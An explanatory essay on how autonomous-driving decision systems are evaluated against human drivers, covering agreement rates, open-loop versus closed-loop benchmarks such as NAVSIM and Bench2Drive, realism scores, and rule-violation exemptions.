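In *Adaptive Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested a decision model on merging and lane-changing traffic from highD and exiD, two collections of drone recordings from German highways. At each point in time, the model decided whether a vehicle should yield to another. It matched the human decision at 9,467 of 11,583 points, or 81.73%.

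Those 11,583 points come from only 188 sequences, or about 62 per sequence. At 25 frames a second, neighbouring points are almost identical, so the test contains far fewer independent decisions than points. The sequences also varied in difficulty. The model matched 77.12% of points in the 145 sequences where the interaction changed over time and, judging by the totals, 97.5% in the other 43. A tester could raise the overall rate by including more of the easy sequences.

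The human decisions in this study were inferred from the vehicles' motion. A driver counted as yielding if they were slowing down or if their acceleration was positive but falling, so a driver who had already pulled ahead and was easing off the accelerator would also count as yielding. The 81.73% agreement rate isn't corrected for chance. If drivers yielded at 70% of the points, a model that always yielded would score 70%. In another test with three cars on a real highway, the agreement rate was 72.73%.

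Essalmi, Garrido and Nashashibi (2024), in *COR-MP*, ran a decision module in a car for about 45 minutes while a person drove. The module scores six manoeuvres for safety, comfort, progress, lane, energy use and surrounding traffic, and picks the one with the best weighted total. The driver was told to drive normally and could not see the module's proposals. On a stretch of five-lane highway, the module and the driver both overtook twice at about the same time, with the module usually proposing to move left a few seconds before the driver did. It also proposed returning to the right more often than the driver did. Near the end, it proposed another move to the left, but the driver stayed in the exit lane because of the planned route, which the module had no information about.

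Essalmi and colleagues show these decisions on a graph instead of calculating an agreement rate. That may be the better choice for one driver and a handful of lane changes, because the graph shows the reason for each mismatch. A second-by-second rate would have counted the early lane changes as partly wrong and the missing route as a bad decision.

Siebinga and colleagues got the 40% figure for their model of human driving from a stricter test of whole manoeuvres. They selected 3,279 recorded moves to the left on German highways and checked what the model did in each situation.

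| Model's behaviour | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lane, like the driver | 1,318 | 40.2% |
| Collided | 875 | 26.7% |
| Stayed behind the vehicle ahead | 593 | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 493 | 15.0% |

An engineer can learn much more from this table than from "60% disagreement", because it separates staying in lane, which might have been reasonable, from colliding or leaving the road, which was not. The second stage of the check covered only how the model carried out acceptable manoeuvres. Even when the model changed lane as the driver had, it had a shorter time to collision than the driver (the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing). When it stayed in lane, it tended to tailgate.

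The test favoured the model in some ways. Siebinga and colleagues fitted a separate version of the model to each lane change, tested it in the same situation and gave it the exact future movements of the surrounding vehicles. They also left out 2,302 lane changes for which the fitting failed. If these counted as mismatches, the rate would be 24%. Because every driver in the sample changed lane, the test could not detect needless lane changes, and a model that always changed lane safely would have scored 100%.

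These three studies compare a system with one recorded driver per situation. Studies that compare a decision module with the pooled answers of many people on rebuilt real traffic are hard to find. *Enhancing Social Decision-Making of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) examined how consistent an algorithm's decisions were with those of 14 participants, but used 28 simulator trials. *SAFe-Copilot* (2025) comes closer to pooling answers. Its participants saw three images and a description of each situation, then said whether the system's plan was the same as theirs, better, worse but acceptable, or unacceptable. These ratings separate harmless differences from bad decisions, which checking only for a match cannot do. But people who see a plan before stating their own may be more inclined to accept it.

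### Can people tell the system from a human?

Some researchers ask people whether a human or a machine is driving, as in the Turing test for conversation, instead of using a reference. Woo and Ahn (2024), in *How to Evaluate Human-likeness of Interaction-aware Driver Models*, showed 92 people 16 simulated clips of a car cutting in front of another. A person controlled the car in some clips, and one of three programs controlled it in the others.

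| Who controlled the car | Viewers who thought it was a human |
|---|---|
| Human | 69% |
| Program optimised in advance | 74% |
| Program based on game theory | 63% |
| Program with fixed rules | 35% |

Almost a third of the answers about the human driver were wrong, so a program doesn't need to reach 100% to pass. Only the program with fixed rules differed significantly from the human. But Woo and Ahn had told the drivers to overtake, so the test could not show whether the programs chose the right moments to do so. In a smaller study, people who drove alongside the programs mentioned clues that all concerned how the car carried out the manoeuvre: sudden steering, unnatural sideways speed and slowing down while crossing the lane marking.

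*Large Language Model based Interactive Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a decision about who goes first. One volunteer drove straight across a simulated intersection without traffic lights while another car turned left across their path. A curtain hid whether a second volunteer or a language model controlled the other car. In 44 trials with 22 volunteers, the drivers correctly identified whether a human or the model was driving 57% of the time, close to chance. They rated the model's driving 3.9 out of 5 for naturalness and the human's 4.1.

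Dong and colleagues call the result preliminary. With 44 trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 70%, so people may be fairly good at spotting the model. This kind of test also rewards a system for making human mistakes. A car might pass despite cutting in too closely, because people do that too, and an unusually patient car might fail.

These tests measure how the system's driving affects other people, which agreement rates leave out. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, 7 of 13 participants said they had driven more conservatively in response to changes in the other vehicle's behaviour, and 5 said they had taken the initiative. Passengers can also judge a system. In *Towards human-compatible autonomous car* (2022), they rode in a real automated car and said whether it felt like riding with a human driver.

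### The Sim Agents realism score

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which began in 2023, tests simulated road users rather than driving systems, but researchers also use its score to measure how human-like a driving system is. A model receives 1.1 seconds of recorded traffic and simulates the next 8 seconds for up to 128 road users. Montali and colleagues define realism as matching the full range of behaviour on real roads, so each model simulates every scene 32 times.

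The scoring program makes a histogram of, for example, each car's speeds across the 32 simulations. It then calculates how probable the recorded speeds are according to that histogram. If the simulated cars often did what the real one did, the probability is high. The program repeats this for nine measures and combines the results as

score = Σ wⱼmⱼ,

where mⱼ is the result for measure j and wⱼ is its weight. As *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) explains, four measures describe speed, acceleration and turning. Three cover collisions, time to collision and the distance to the nearest object, and two cover the road edge. SUMO, a traffic simulator that uses formulas instead of learning from recordings, scored 0.653.

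In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse tested the scoring method itself. On recordings without collisions or cars leaving the road, an exact copy of the recorded traffic scored 0.82, and random movement scored 0.454. A score of 0.75 is therefore only 0.07 below that of an exact copy.

Collisions and leaving the road make up half of the score, and the program checks only whether each happened at least once in a simulation. When Cornelisse added one collision to each of the 32 simulations, the score fell from 0.82 to 0.57. Adding a collision at every moment of a single simulation hardly changed the score.

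The recordings also contain errors. In 5,000 randomly chosen scenes, 4.2% of the recorded paths included a collision and 16.3% left the road. Cornelisse attributes the collisions almost entirely to faulty labels. A simulated driver that copied the recordings but never collided or left the road scored 0.72, which would have ranked 35th of 36 on the leaderboard. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) found a similar conflict between realism and safety. A model trained on 52 days of human driving scored 0.755, while models that learned mainly by driving among copies of themselves scored 0.725 but collided less often.

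A higher realism score doesn't necessarily mean a closer match to the recorded path. *Multiverse Transformer* (2023), which describes the winner of the first challenge, notes that the entry with the lowest minADE had a lower realism score than some others.

The score's most serious omission for comparing driving decisions is timing. A car that slows down for the first three seconds and one that slows down for the last three can have the same histogram of speeds, even if only the first gave way to a pedestrian. Cornelisse recommends treating collisions as a separate safety requirement, taking timing into account, and directly measuring how drivers yield, negotiate and choose gaps in traffic.

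## Does agreement on recordings predict how a system drives on its own?

In a recorded scene, a system decides from a position that a human driver reached, whereas a system driving on its own decides from positions it reached itself. Since 2018, several studies have tested the same systems both ways and calculated the correlation between the results. A correlation of 1 means that the two results rise and fall together, 0 means that they are unrelated, and −1 means that systems that do better in one test do worse in the other. The published correlations range from clearly negative to 0.90, depending on what the test on recordings measured and which systems took part.

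### How small errors add up

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system steers slightly too far to the right on a straight road and drifts from the human driver's path by 10 centimetres a second. In an open-loop test, every new recorded image puts the car back where the human was, so the system is never more than 10 centimetres off after one second. If the system controls the car, the car is a metre off after 10 seconds and may be crossing the centre line. A person would notice the drift and steer back, but the system may not be able to if the car was always in the middle of its lane in the recordings it learned from.

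*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) points out that errors that vary randomly from moment to moment may only make the car weave a little, whereas a constant bias in one direction builds up and leads to a crash. The average error can be the same in both cases.

A standard argument about systems that learn by imitation shows how quickly mistakes could multiply. Suppose a drive consists of T decisions, and the system makes a mistake with probability ε in any situation that a human driver would have reached. On recordings, the expected number of mistakes is εT. Now suppose that the system drives on its own and that its first mistake takes it into an unfamiliar situation, where it gets every later decision wrong as well. If the first mistake comes at decision t, there are T − t + 1 mistakes in total. The probability that the first mistake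 comes at any particular decision is at most ε, so the expected number of mistakes is at most

ε × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1) / 2.

If ε is 0.001, the limit is 0.055 mistakes for 10 decisions and 5.05 for 100. A drive ten times as long can therefore have about 90 times as many mistakes, while the number on recordings grows only tenfold.

This is a worst case, because it assumes the system never recovers. If the system always returned to a familiar situation after at most five mistakes, the limit would be 5εT, or 0.5 mistakes in 100 decisions, and would grow only in proportion to the length of the drive. The argument also treats every departure from the human's choice as an equally serious mistake. An agreement rate gives an estimate of ε but does not measure how well the system recovers, which makes a tenfold difference in this example.

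### Predicting the driver from the car's own motion

A system can also match the human driver without camera or lidar data. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) built a model whose only input is 21 numbers that describe the car's recent path, its speed and acceleration, and a command to go left, right or straight on. It predicted the driver's path over the next 3 seconds with an average error of 0.29 metres. VAD and UniAD, two well-known systems that use cameras, had errors of 0.37 and 1.03 metres.

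With only the recent path as input, the model's error was 0.97 metres. Adding acceleration reduced it to 0.49 metres, then adding speed reduced it to 0.35 and adding the command to 0.29. The command revealed part of the human driver's future path, because it was "left" or "right" whenever the driver would move more than 2 metres to that side within 3 seconds. Zhai and colleagues call their model an "impractical toy" that could not drive on a real road.

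Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found that 73.9% of nuScenes consists of driving straight ahead, where a car's current motion is usually enough to predict what it will do next. When they replaced all of VAD's camera images with blank ones, VAD could no longer detect any objects, but its average error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they left the images alone and halved the speed reading, the error rose to 3.19 metres. VAD was evidently predicting the path mainly from the car's own motion.

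This matters just as much when testers compare decisions instead of paths. If the recorded driver in the van scene has already begun to brake, a system that predicts continued braking will appear to follow the van, even if it never detected the van. Testers can repeat the blank-image experiment on their own system. If the system's agreement rate hardly falls, that rate is not evidence that the system can interpret traffic.

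Researchers can also remove scenes that are too easy. In *NAVSIM*, a car that kept its speed and direction scored 79% on the unfiltered recordings, compared with 91% for the human drivers. *NAVSIM* then removed the scenes in which this strategy scored more than 80% and those in which the human scored less than 80%. On the remaining scenes, the strategy scored 22% and the human drivers scored 95%.

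### Similar errors, different driving

Codevilla and colleagues trained 45 driving models in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and tested each at 11 points during its training. The models chose only the steering angle. In the open-loop test, the researchers compared this angle with the choice of an expert, a program with perfect knowledge of the simulated town rather than a human. In the closed-loop test, each model tried to complete 25 trips in an unfamiliar town. The table shows the absolute value of the correlation between the open-loop results and the share of trips completed.

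| Open-loop measure | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Squared steering error, front camera | 0.39 |
| The same, with disturbances added to the expert's driving | 0.54 |
| The same measure, with views from three cameras | 0.77 |
| Absolute steering error, front camera | 0.61 |
| Wrong direction (left, straight or right), front camera | 0.65 |

The disturbances and the side cameras helped because they showed the models situations away from the expert's normal path, so the test partly measured how well the models could recover. Testers who collect human decisions could similarly start some simulator scenes with the ego vehicle closer to the van than the recorded driver ever was, and ask new drivers to choose what to do from there.

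The last row offers some support for comparing decisions rather than exact movements, since errors in steering direction predicted driving better than the squared error in the steering angle. But choosing between left, straight and right is much simpler than choosing between manoeuvres, and a correlation of 0.65 still leaves many exceptions. The exact figures also depend on the analysis. Codevilla and colleagues left out the half of the results with the worst open-loop scores, which tends to weaken a correlation, and counted the same model several times at different stages of training.

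Two of the models had similar steering errors, but one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of them. The first typically crashed because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. Such a turn lasts only a few seconds, so it has little effect on the average error over a long recording.

Agreement rates on real traffic can hide the same problem. Codevilla and colleagues also examined three models that chose between accelerating, braking, turning left and turning right in videos of city driving. The models matched the human drivers in 78.0% to 83.3% of cases overall, in about 90% when the driver went straight, and in 32.4% to 50.7% when the driver turned. Testers should therefore report agreement separately for each kind of decision, especially the rare ones.

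### Planners that predict well and drive badly

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compares seven planners on 1,118 nuPlan scenes. The open-loop score measures how closely a planned 8-second path matches the human driver's. The closed-loop scores measure qualities such as safety, progress and comfort while the planner controls the car for 15 seconds. All scores run from 0 to 100.

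| Planner | Type | Open-loop | Closed-loop, reactive traffic | Closed-loop, log replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 54 | 50 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 55 | 59 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 | 53 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 72 | 73 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 92 | 93 |
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 77 | 76 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Both | 84 | 92 | 93 |

PDM-Open had the best open-loop score although it received only the car's own motion and the centre line of its route, and no information about other road users. In one simulated scene, its errors built up until the car left the road. In the same scene, IDM got a low open-loop score because it took a different lane from the human, but a high closed-loop score because it stayed on the road.

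Some changes helped a system predict the human driver but made it drive worse in reactive traffic. When Dauner and colleagues made IDM accelerate more gently, its open-loop score rose from 38 to 48, but its score in reactive traffic fell from 77 to 54. When a version of PDM-Open without the centre line also received the car's past motion, its open-loop score rose by 3 points, but its score in reactive traffic fell by 13.

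PDM-Hybrid gets twice the open-loop score of PDM-Closed, although both planners drive the car identically in simulation. PDM-Hybrid uses PDM-Closed's plan for the first 2 seconds and adjusts the rest of the path to be closer to human driving. The simulator's controller uses only the first 2 seconds of each plan before the planner makes a new one, so the adjustment never affects how the car moves.

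The negative relationship is partly due to the design of this test. PDM-Closed chooses its plans with a formula that closely resembles nuPlan's closed-loop score, which gives it an advantage. IDM may also benefit from traffic that follows the same rules, as Karnchanachari and colleagues suspected, but it beat the four learned planners in log replay too. The open-loop score measures distance from the human driver's position over 8 seconds, so it penalises a planner that makes the same decision as the human but brakes later. These results show that a planner can predict a path well and drive badly, but not that agreement on manoeuvres would be equally misleading.

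*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) defends open-loop tests on similar grounds, arguing that they are still useful for developing systems quickly and that the real problem is the choice of scenes and measures.

### Open-loop tests that predict driving better

*NAVSIM* scores a planned path on whether it would be safe and make progress, rather than on its distance from the human's path. To check this score, the researchers ran a large set of learned and rule-based planners through 396 difficult scenes in the nuPlan simulator, mostly with log replay. The new score matched the closed-loop results better than the older distance-based score did. Some of this improvement is unsurprising, because the *NAVSIM* score is a faster version of nuPlan's closed-loop score. The planners also received correct maps and tracks, so the comparison did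 not cover systems that drive from camera images.

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds a second stage. The system plans 4 seconds of driving, then receives an artificial view that depends on where the first plan led, and plans another 4 seconds from there. In the van scene, it could begin to overtake in the first stage and would have to deal with the oncoming car in the second. The combined score correlated strongly with 8-second closed-loop results in nuPlan, particularly for learned planners. This tests whether a system can continue sensibly from a position it created, but errors can build up only once. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* places pseudo-simulation between open-loop and closed-loop testing.

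A more demanding check is to compare scores on real recordings with driving in a different simulator. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses published results for eight end-to-end systems to compare each system's NAVSIM score with its driving score in Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA. The driving score is the share of the route completed, reduced by a penalty for each offence.

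| System | *NAVSIM* score | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 83.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 89.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 66.8 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 73.9 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 60.0 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 45.8 |

The correlation between the two rankings is 0.90, which is high given how different the tests are. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 between distance from the recorded path and driving score across seven systems, although the figures they list give −0.14. A good measure of error would have a correlation close to −1, so distance was a poor predictor in either case.

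SafeDrive is the main exception. It was the best of the eight systems at avoiding collisions and staying on the road in *NAVSIM* but came fifth in Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overcautious driving, which Bench2Drive can penalise as too slow, but their own data give reason to doubt this. SafeDrive made more progress in *NAVSIM* than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, which both beat it in Bench2Drive, and the scoring rules used for these eight results count slow driving separately.

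*NAVSIM*'s progress score had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the driving score, but its collision score had a correlation of only 0.45. All eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100 for collisions, so the collision score barely distinguished them. The overall correlation of 0.90 is therefore better evidence that *NAVSIM* predicts which systems will complete their routes than that it predicts which will avoid crashes.

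There is less evidence that scores based on human ratings predict how a system drives on its own. When Xu and colleagues trained a simple model on rare events, gave it images from more cameras and let it generate several paths per scene, its Rater Feedback Score rose from 7.14 to 7.39. The researchers expected these changes to improve its driving, but they measured the score only on recordings. The systems on their leaderboard never drove on their own, because simulating the camera images realistically would have required too much computing power. The leaderboard therefore can't show whether a system that scores 8.1 drives better than one that scores 7.9.

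### Does it help to compare similar systems?

Systems from different developers differ in their sensors, training data and design, any of which could affect open-loop and closed-loop results differently. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a technical report on Waymo's research, avoids this problem by comparing models of the same design that differ in size and in the amount of computing used to train them. Larger models trained with more computing predicted recorded driving better and failed less often in 30-second closed-loop simulations. The report concludes that open-loop results can be a good guide to closed-loop performance, and suggests that earlier studies found otherwise because they compared dissimilar systems.

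A simulation counted as a failure if the model caused a collision or if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver. The closed-loop result therefore also partly measured agreement with the human. A model that safely overtook a van could fail because the recorded driver had stayed behind it.

*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) also compared models of the same design and reached the opposite conclusion. The researchers trained them on between 16 and 8,192 hours of recorded driving. With more data, the models' predictions kept getting closer to the human drivers' paths, but the distance they drove in a simulator before leaving the road stopped improving after 256 hours of data, at about 1 kilometre. The test covered only two highway scenarios with little traffic, and the simulated images may have looked unfamiliar to models trained on real ones. Adjusting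 the training images to reduce this difference did not help. Even among similar systems, therefore, better predictions do not guarantee better driving.

### From a group of systems to a new one

A developer usually wants to evaluate one new system, and a correlation across existing systems is weak evidence about how that one will perform. The correlation can also depend heavily on which systems are included. In the results from Dauner and colleagues, the rank correlation between the open-loop score and the closed-loop score in reactive traffic is −0.77 for the first six planners in their table, but −0.36 when PDM-Hybrid is added. If a new system works differently from all the others, as PDM-Hybrid did, the old correlation may not apply to it.

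A high correlation can also come mainly from large differences between good and bad systems. *NAVSIM* put 25 of the 28 pairs among the eight systems in the Bench2Drive comparison in the right order. Among the four systems with the highest *NAVSIM* scores, it put two of the six pairs in the wrong order. Developers choosing between two good versions of their software face this harder comparison. Chance also affects the order, because the same system's driving score can vary by about 5 points between runs.

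A correlation also does not show how well a system has to score before it is safe. All eight systems could rank in the same order in both tests and still crash too often to be allowed on a road.

### Simulated driving is also a substitute

All of these studies used simulators to test how the systems drive on their own, so the results depend on the simulator and the scoring rules. Hydra-NeXt scored 65.89 on Bench2Drive's routes under one set of rules and 73.86 under another. Codevilla and colleagues compared two closed-loop measures of the same models: the average share of the distance to the destination that they covered, and the distance they drove between offences. The correlation between the two was only 0.44, so an open-loop test is unlikely to predict both equally well.

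*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of testing the same four systems in the same simulator, CARLA. The public CARLA Leaderboard gives each system an overall score. The other method placed the car in critical situations where it could still drive safely but had no room to spare, such as joining a main road in front of an approaching vehicle. The two evaluations differed significantly.

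Simulated traffic is also least reliable where the system drives differently from the human. Zhang and colleagues note that models of other road users perform worse the further the ego vehicle moves from its recorded path.

Guan and colleagues recommend using at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop test with reactive traffic. This is sensible because the recordings contain real traffic and the simulation shows whether errors build up. But the two tests together do not replace a comparison with how the system drives on real roads. Codevilla and colleagues expected the weak correlation they found in the CARLA simulator to hold on real roads, though not necessarily with the same figures, and called for a study with physical vehicles. A company that runs its software silently while people drive could do such a study by comparing each new version's agreement rate with how often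 safety drivers have to take over from that version on the same roads.

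## When the system and the human disagree, which one is right?

In an example with invented numbers, a company compares its system with the recorded drivers in 200 scenes and finds 30 disagreements, an agreement rate of 85%. Reviewers then judge every decision as safe or unsafe, where "unsafe" means that it creates an unacceptable risk of a crash, even if no crash follows. There are four possible cases.

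| Case | Same decision | Different decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 167 | 18 | 185 |
| Only the system safe | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Only the human safe | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Neither safe | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

The system disagreed with the drivers in 15% of the scenes, but most of these disagreements were between two safe options. The system made 11 unsafe decisions (5.5%), and the drivers made 7 (3.5%).

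The agreement rate gives only the bottom row of the table. If the drivers made 7 unsafe decisions and the agreement rate was 85%, the system could have made anywhere from 0 to 37 unsafe decisions. The total would be 0 if all 7 human errors were among the disagreements and the system always chose safely, and 37 if the system shared all 7 errors and also chose unsafely in all 30 disagreements.

Correcting the system's own errors may make it safer than training it to agree with the drivers more often. If it copied the drivers in all 200 scenes, it would make the same 7 unsafe decisions they did. If engineers corrected only its own 8 errors, agreement would rise to just 89%, but 3 unsafe decisions would remain instead of 7.

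Testers who examine only disagreements will never find the 3 errors that the system and the human driver share. Even if they also reviewed 30 of the 170 agreements at random, they would have a 56% chance of finding none of these errors. Because human review costs more than automatic checks, it makes sense to run the automatic checks on every scene and have people review only the disagreements and a sample of the agreements.

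### Judging a disagreement without assuming the human was right

Traffic rules settle some disagreements. Politie's *De regels van een fietszone* (2025) quotes the Belgian highway code, under which motor vehicles in a cycle zone may not overtake cyclists or exceed 30 km/h. If the van scene were in such a zone, overtaking would be wrong even if every recorded driver had done it, because the ego vehicle would pass the cyclist as well as the van. But a legal decision can still be dangerous, and sometimes it is sensible to break a rule, such as by crossing a solid line to get around a fallen tree. Testers also need an accurate map to know which rules apply on each street.

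Another option is to calculate the time to collision. Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations*, report that researchers have proposed thresholds between 1.5 and 4 seconds for a critical situation, and they use 2 seconds. In the original van scene, the ego vehicle finishes overtaking 3 seconds before it would have met the oncoming car, so the overtake is acceptable with a 2-second threshold but critical with a 4-second one.

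Time to collision also doesn't measure how severe a collision would be. The ego vehicle starts 20 metres behind the van and is closing at 7 metres per second, so a driver who decides to follow has a time to collision of 2.9 seconds before braking takes effect. By this measure, following is slightly more dangerous than overtaking. But a mistake when following would mean hitting the van at up to 7 metres per second, whereas a mistake when overtaking could mean a head-on collision at 25 metres per second.

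The same overtake can look safer when measured by *post-encroachment time*, the time between one vehicle leaving an area and another entering it. After the ego vehicle left the oncoming lane, the oncoming car would take about 5.8 seconds to reach the same spot, almost twice the time to collision.

Testers can also simulate both decisions and compare the results. Log replay favours the human's decision, because the recorded traffic had responded to it. If the recorded driver overtook the van and the oncoming driver slowed down to make room, the oncoming car will slow down again in the simulation. If the recorded driver followed the van, the oncoming driver had no reason to slow down, so the oncoming car will not slow down in the simulation even if the system overtakes.

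A single simulation also shows only one outcome, and a reckless overtake often ends without a crash. Testers can repeat the scene with a faster oncoming car or a van that swings out, but they have to estimate how likely each variation is.

Testers can ask experts to judge the remaining disagreements. The testers should show both decisions as animations in the same style and in random order, without revealing which one a person made. Each animation should begin with the traffic as the driver saw it, and the experts should rate the options before they see what happened next. Otherwise, hindsight could affect their ratings, as it could in *WOD-E2E*.

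Experts may still be able to tell that a machine is driving, as most of Woo and Ahn's viewers could when the car followed fixed rules. They also disagree with each other, as those interviewed by Suryana and colleagues did about the car stuck behind a cyclist. Their time is best spent on scenes where the automatic checks conflict.

### Rule-breaking and noise in recorded driving

Kurenkov and colleagues, some of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, looked for dangerous and illegal driving in four collections of recorded traffic. Vehicles with sensors collected the Lyft, nuPlan and Argoverse 2 data, and drones collected the DeepUrban data. The researchers divided the recordings into 11-second scenes and flagged road users who crossed certain thresholds. The table gives the share of tracked road users they flagged. For the first three collections, it covers the training data.

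| Reason for the flag | Lyft | nuPlan | Argoverse 2 | DeepUrban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed above 14 m/s | 4.48% | 1.32% | 6.32% | 3.01% |
| Acceleration or braking above 6 m/s² | 9.57% | 1.32% | 11.66% | 0.00% |
| Time to collision below 2 s | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.42% | 0.00% |
| Less than 1.5 m from a pedestrian at a crossing | 0.00% | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.01% |
| Less than 1.5 m to the side of a cyclist | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.04% |
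| Crossing a solid line | 0.16% | 0.88% | 0.78% | 0.04% |

Many of these flags are probably measurement errors. More than a tenth of road users in Argoverse 2 appear to brake or accelerate that violently, which is implausible because almost none do in the drone recordings. Some speeds in the Lyft data reach almost 100 metres per second, or 360 km/h, and some vehicles appear to be more than 3 metres over a solid line because the software got their heading or size wrong. Kurenkov and colleagues recommend filtering such data thoroughly before using it.

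They interpret the larger share of short times to collision in Argoverse 2 as a distinct driving pattern. Noise in each vehicle's measured acceleration, which their calculation uses, could explain some of the difference.

The table can also make bad driving look rarer than it is. The shares for cyclists are tiny because the researchers divided by all road users, most of whom were probably not near a cyclist. In every dataset except Lyft, at least a quarter of the measured sideways distances to cyclists were below 1.5 metres. Some of these may be harmless, such as when a car and a cyclist wait side by side at a light.

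The speed flag doesn't reliably detect speeding either. Kurenkov and colleagues used a threshold of 14 metres per second, or about 50 km/h, on every road. The flag therefore marks cars that legally exceed that speed on faster roads and misses a car driving at 44 km/h in a 30 km/h zone.

For these reasons, testers can't use the table to estimate how often the human reference is wrong. The table covers all tracked road users, while testers usually compare the system with the driver of the recording vehicle, which measures its own speed and acceleration accurately. If that driver seems to have broken a rule, testers should check the video before deciding whether the driver broke it or the data is wrong.

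### Excusing what the human driver also did

The second version of *NAVSIM* deals with such cases automatically. If the recorded driver broke a rule, it ignores the same violation by the system. The formula, as given in *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), is equivalent to

NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × HC + 2 × LK + 2 × EC) / 16.

NC, DAC, EP and TTC still stand for collisions, drivable area, progress and time to collision. DDC penalises driving in the oncoming lane, TLC penalises running a red light, and LK measures lane keeping. HC measures comfort, including the change from the recorded motion to the planned path, and EC measures consistency between plans made at neighbouring moments. If the human driver's path scores 0 on a term, the system's score on that term is set to 1 before the calculation. According to *PlanWAM* (2026),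 this rule applies to every term.

The exemption makes a large difference in the van scene. *CodeWAM* (2026) explains that DDC is 1 if the car travels less than 2 metres in the oncoming lane within one second, 0.5 from 2 metres to just under 6, and 0 from 6 metres. A car that overtakes at 12 metres per second gets a DDC of 0, which makes its whole score 0, even though the centre line is broken and overtaking may be legal. If the recorded driver also overtook, DDC becomes 1 and the system can get full marks. The system's score therefore depends on whether the recording happened to come from one of the 7 drivers in 20 who overtook.

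*DriveFuture* (2026) gives two reasons for the exemption. The violation may be an error in the labels, or the situation may have required it. A system shouldn't lose points for driving where the human drove if the map puts a lane boundary in the wrong place, or if a parked lorry blocked the lane and everyone had to drive around it. Without the exemption, developers would have an incentive to build a system that waits behind the lorry.

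The main argument against the exemption is that people also break rules for bad reasons. If the recorded driver ran a red light because of a phone call, a system that runs the same light loses no points. The exemption then counts a "neither safe" case as "both safe", which hides the shared errors that are already hardest to find. In principle it also covers collisions, although this should be rare if the second version still excludes scenes in which the human's path scored badly under the original formula.

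The exemption also doesn't require the two violations to be similar. The human may have crossed the line for one second to pass a lorry, while the system stays in the oncoming lane for four seconds. The threshold also means that a larger violation can score higher. If both the human and the system travel 5 metres in the oncoming lane within a second, the system's DDC is 0.5, but if both travel 7 metres, it is 1.

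The exemption is a reasonable way to deal with faulty labels but a poor way to judge decisions. Testers could calculate the score with and without it and have someone review the scenes where the two scores differ. They should also check which version of the scoring program produced a published score. *DriveFuture* marks results from before the official leaderboard corrected this rule, because the earlier program could penalise a system for something the human had also done.

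### When driving like a human is the problem

In November 2026, Woodard joked in *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving* (2026) that Tesla's system was becoming more human by speeding and overtaking bicycles. The system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), steers, accelerates and brakes, but a person has to watch the road and be ready to take over. The findings about speeding and overtaking came from *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026), a study by johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. The group drove about 400 kilometres over three days in July, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026).

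In the Brussels region, the system exceeded the limit in 55% of the 30 km/h sections tested, and its average speed in those sections was 44 km/h. It broke the 20 km/h limit in 42% of the tests in residential zones. The group cites the World Health Organization's estimate that a car is almost six times as likely to kill a pedestrian at 44 km/h as at 30 km/h. In cycle streets, the system repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists, which is illegal there. Otherwise, it was generally cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists, and often gave way to them.

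The study doesn't show that the system was copying human drivers, because the group did not measure how people drive on the same streets. Another plausible explanation is that the system was using the wrong speed limit. Landymore (2026), in *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists*, reports that the car displayed the wrong limit in 90% of the zones, often showing 50 km/h shortly after recognising a 30 km/h sign. If the software was using a limit of 50 km/h, driving at 44 km/h resulted from that error, not from a decision to speed.

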